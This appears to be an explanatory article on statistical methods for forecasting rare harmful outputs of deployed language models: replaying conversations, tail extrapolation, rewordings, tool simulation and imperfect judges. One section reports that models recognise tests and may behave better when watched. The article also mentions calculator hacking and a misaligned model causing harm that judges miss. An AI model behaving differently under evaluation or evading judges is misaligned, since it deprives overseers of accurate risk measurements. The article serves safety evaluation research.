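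Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Eshra and colleagues, who were not involved in OpenAI's work, cite this limit as a reason to use rare-event methods instead.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still, because an automated audit first has to detect them. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 found none. This result supports only the claim that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of responses, assuming the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times. At a billion responses a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 29,000 times a day.

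The audit would have found calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. This is the only direct evidence that the audit works before release, but the researchers ran the check after release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

They propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for the oversampling, which is a form of importance sampling. This could measure rarer failures, but not ones that depend on a feature missing from the old conversations.

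### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to failures too rare to appear in it. For each query c in the test, they measure p(c), the probability that the model's answer is harmful. They then forecast Q(n), the value of p(c) that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p(c) to expect among n queries.

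They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(c)), which rises as p(c) rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the sample gives a and b. Setting S equal to 1/n then gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

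(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its own previous line.)

Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by a third of its current size each time the queries become ten times rarer. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 has a risk above 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a risk above 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

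The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types, and the line corresponds to the Gumbel type. The theory doesn't guarantee this type for these scores, but Jones and colleagues expect it by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training.

Their main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than that of any harmful answer.

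The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The main method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average.

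In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated real instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the highest risks were much larger in this test, which left less room for error.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. That chance can be high even if each query's risk is small, because the risks add up.

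### When the tail changes shape

Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the larger set from the same distribution, and the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the sample. Forecasting for a billion queries from a sample of 1,000 would mean extending the line to a set a million times the size of the sample.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large forecasting errors over much shorter distances. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

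The forecast assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line. If they rise faster than that, the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, it is too high. The forecast can also fail because the sample lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that the model handles badly. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such query, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. The ten highest scores in the sample then come from other kinds of query, so fitting a better curve to them wouldn't correct the forecast.

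Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error, with safeguards against making the model riskier. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3, or about 1.8 for the error itself. But the training can only correct for kinds of prompts that appear in the large set.

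### Reworded and unseen queries

Forecasts from individual queries also depend on how users phrase their requests. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past the target model's refusals. They then applied their importance-sampling estimator to every version.

Rewording a query often changed its estimated risk by several powers of ten. One rewording of the Phi-4 query mentioned above raised the estimated probability from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.15%. For another Phi-4 query, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

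Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the change, but plain sampling confirmed that much of it is real. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. A few rewordings also changed the request itself. One left out the user's admission that a credit card dispute was meant to "trick" a shop, which made the request look more innocent.

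A single wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a request, but estimates for many queries can still describe a population. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with a risk of at most τ. The probability that at least one of n new, independent queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 0.1% of queries exceed τ, the probability that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and report that the formula gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%.

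They seem to have split the individual rewordings at random, rather than the original requests. If so, almost every request had versions in both parts, so the result applies to new wordings of familiar requests and doesn't show that the method can forecast the risk of new requests. The estimated F also can't forecast risks above the highest in the sample, because it gives them zero probability. Forecasting those risks requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, with the same assumption about the tail.

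### Changes in users and tools

Even a forecast that is exactly right for last month's conversations can be wrong after release if people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which reduces the effect of gradual changes in use. But those conversations contain no requests for features that didn't exist yet, and attackers adapt to each new model.

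Tool use causes a separate problem, because a coding model may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and outside services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the commands. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff used the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

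A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real sessions with simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. But GPT-5.4 also ran the simulator, and a model may miss flaws in its own output. Sessions that look real could also still differ in how often rare failures occur. The researchers give forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but no rates after release to compare them with.

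### Failures that occur together

The 100 failures a day in the opening example are an average, which holds whether or not failures are independent. If failures come in groups of 10,000, because a jailbreak spreads online or an app adds the same faulty instructions to every query, the same average means that about one day in 100 has 10,000 failures and the rest have none. A short trial would probably find no failures. The formula 1 − F(τ)^n assumes independent queries, so it would wrongly predict a failure almost every day.

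Testers can sample whole apps or groups of users instead of single queries, which makes the confidence bounds more reliable for groups that already exist. The developer has to keep measuring after release to catch new groups. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest risk among live queries and updating the forecast as it grows. This gives some warning if the risk rises gradually, but little if a new jailbreak works immediately.

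### Models that recognize a test

A test underestimates the failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and similar features of the format made most of the tests easy to recognize.

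Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones. The replay rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on this measure and on two others, which were based on what the model wrote in its reasoning about tests and oversight.

In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own release. Before a real launch, the new model would continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might recognize the test from the difference in style. The two measures based on reasoning would also miss a model that recognizes a test without saying so in its reasoning.

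### Judges that make more mistakes than the model

Suppose the true failure rate is 10^−6, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. A million outputs then contain about one real failure and 100 false flags, so about 99% of the flags are false.

In general, if the judge catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, the share of outputs it flags is

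r = tp + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f)/(t − f).

This formula can correct the estimate, but only if f is known extremely precisely. In the example, an error of 10^−7 in f changes the estimate of p by 10%. To measure f that precisely, people would have to check about 10 billion harmless outputs.

Having people review only the flagged outputs takes much less work. Among 100 million outputs, the judge would flag about 100 real failures and 10,000 harmless outputs. Reviewing all 10,100 would give an estimate with a relative error of about 10%. But the review can't recover failures that the judge doesn't flag. If the judge misses half of the failures, people would have to look for the rest among unflagged outputs, of which only one in 2 million is a failure. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that judges don't detect.

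A second judge can also filter the flags. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's and equally rare, it will wrongly confirm only about one false flag in 10,000. But two language models may well make similar mistakes. If the second judge confirms even 10% of the false flags, ten false flags will remain for every real failure.

Importance sampling doesn't correct for the judge's mistakes, because it estimates the probability of a flag, whether or not the flag is right. If the judge wrongly flags one in a billion of Phi-4's ordinary answers to the query whose estimate is 5 × 10^−12, the true probability of a flag is about 10^−9, so the estimate is too low even as an estimate of flags.

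Using the same judge before and after release, as OpenAI did, can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 responses in 100,000 both times, and the true rate is 1 in 100,000 in the replay and 4 in 100,000 after release. The measured rates are about 11 and 14 in 100,000, so a forecast that is off by a factor of four appears to be off by less than 30%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their validated judges may be imperfect and that all their rates measure how often the judges flag responses. People could check a sample of flags from before and after release to find out how much of the agreement comes from the judge making the same mistakes both times.
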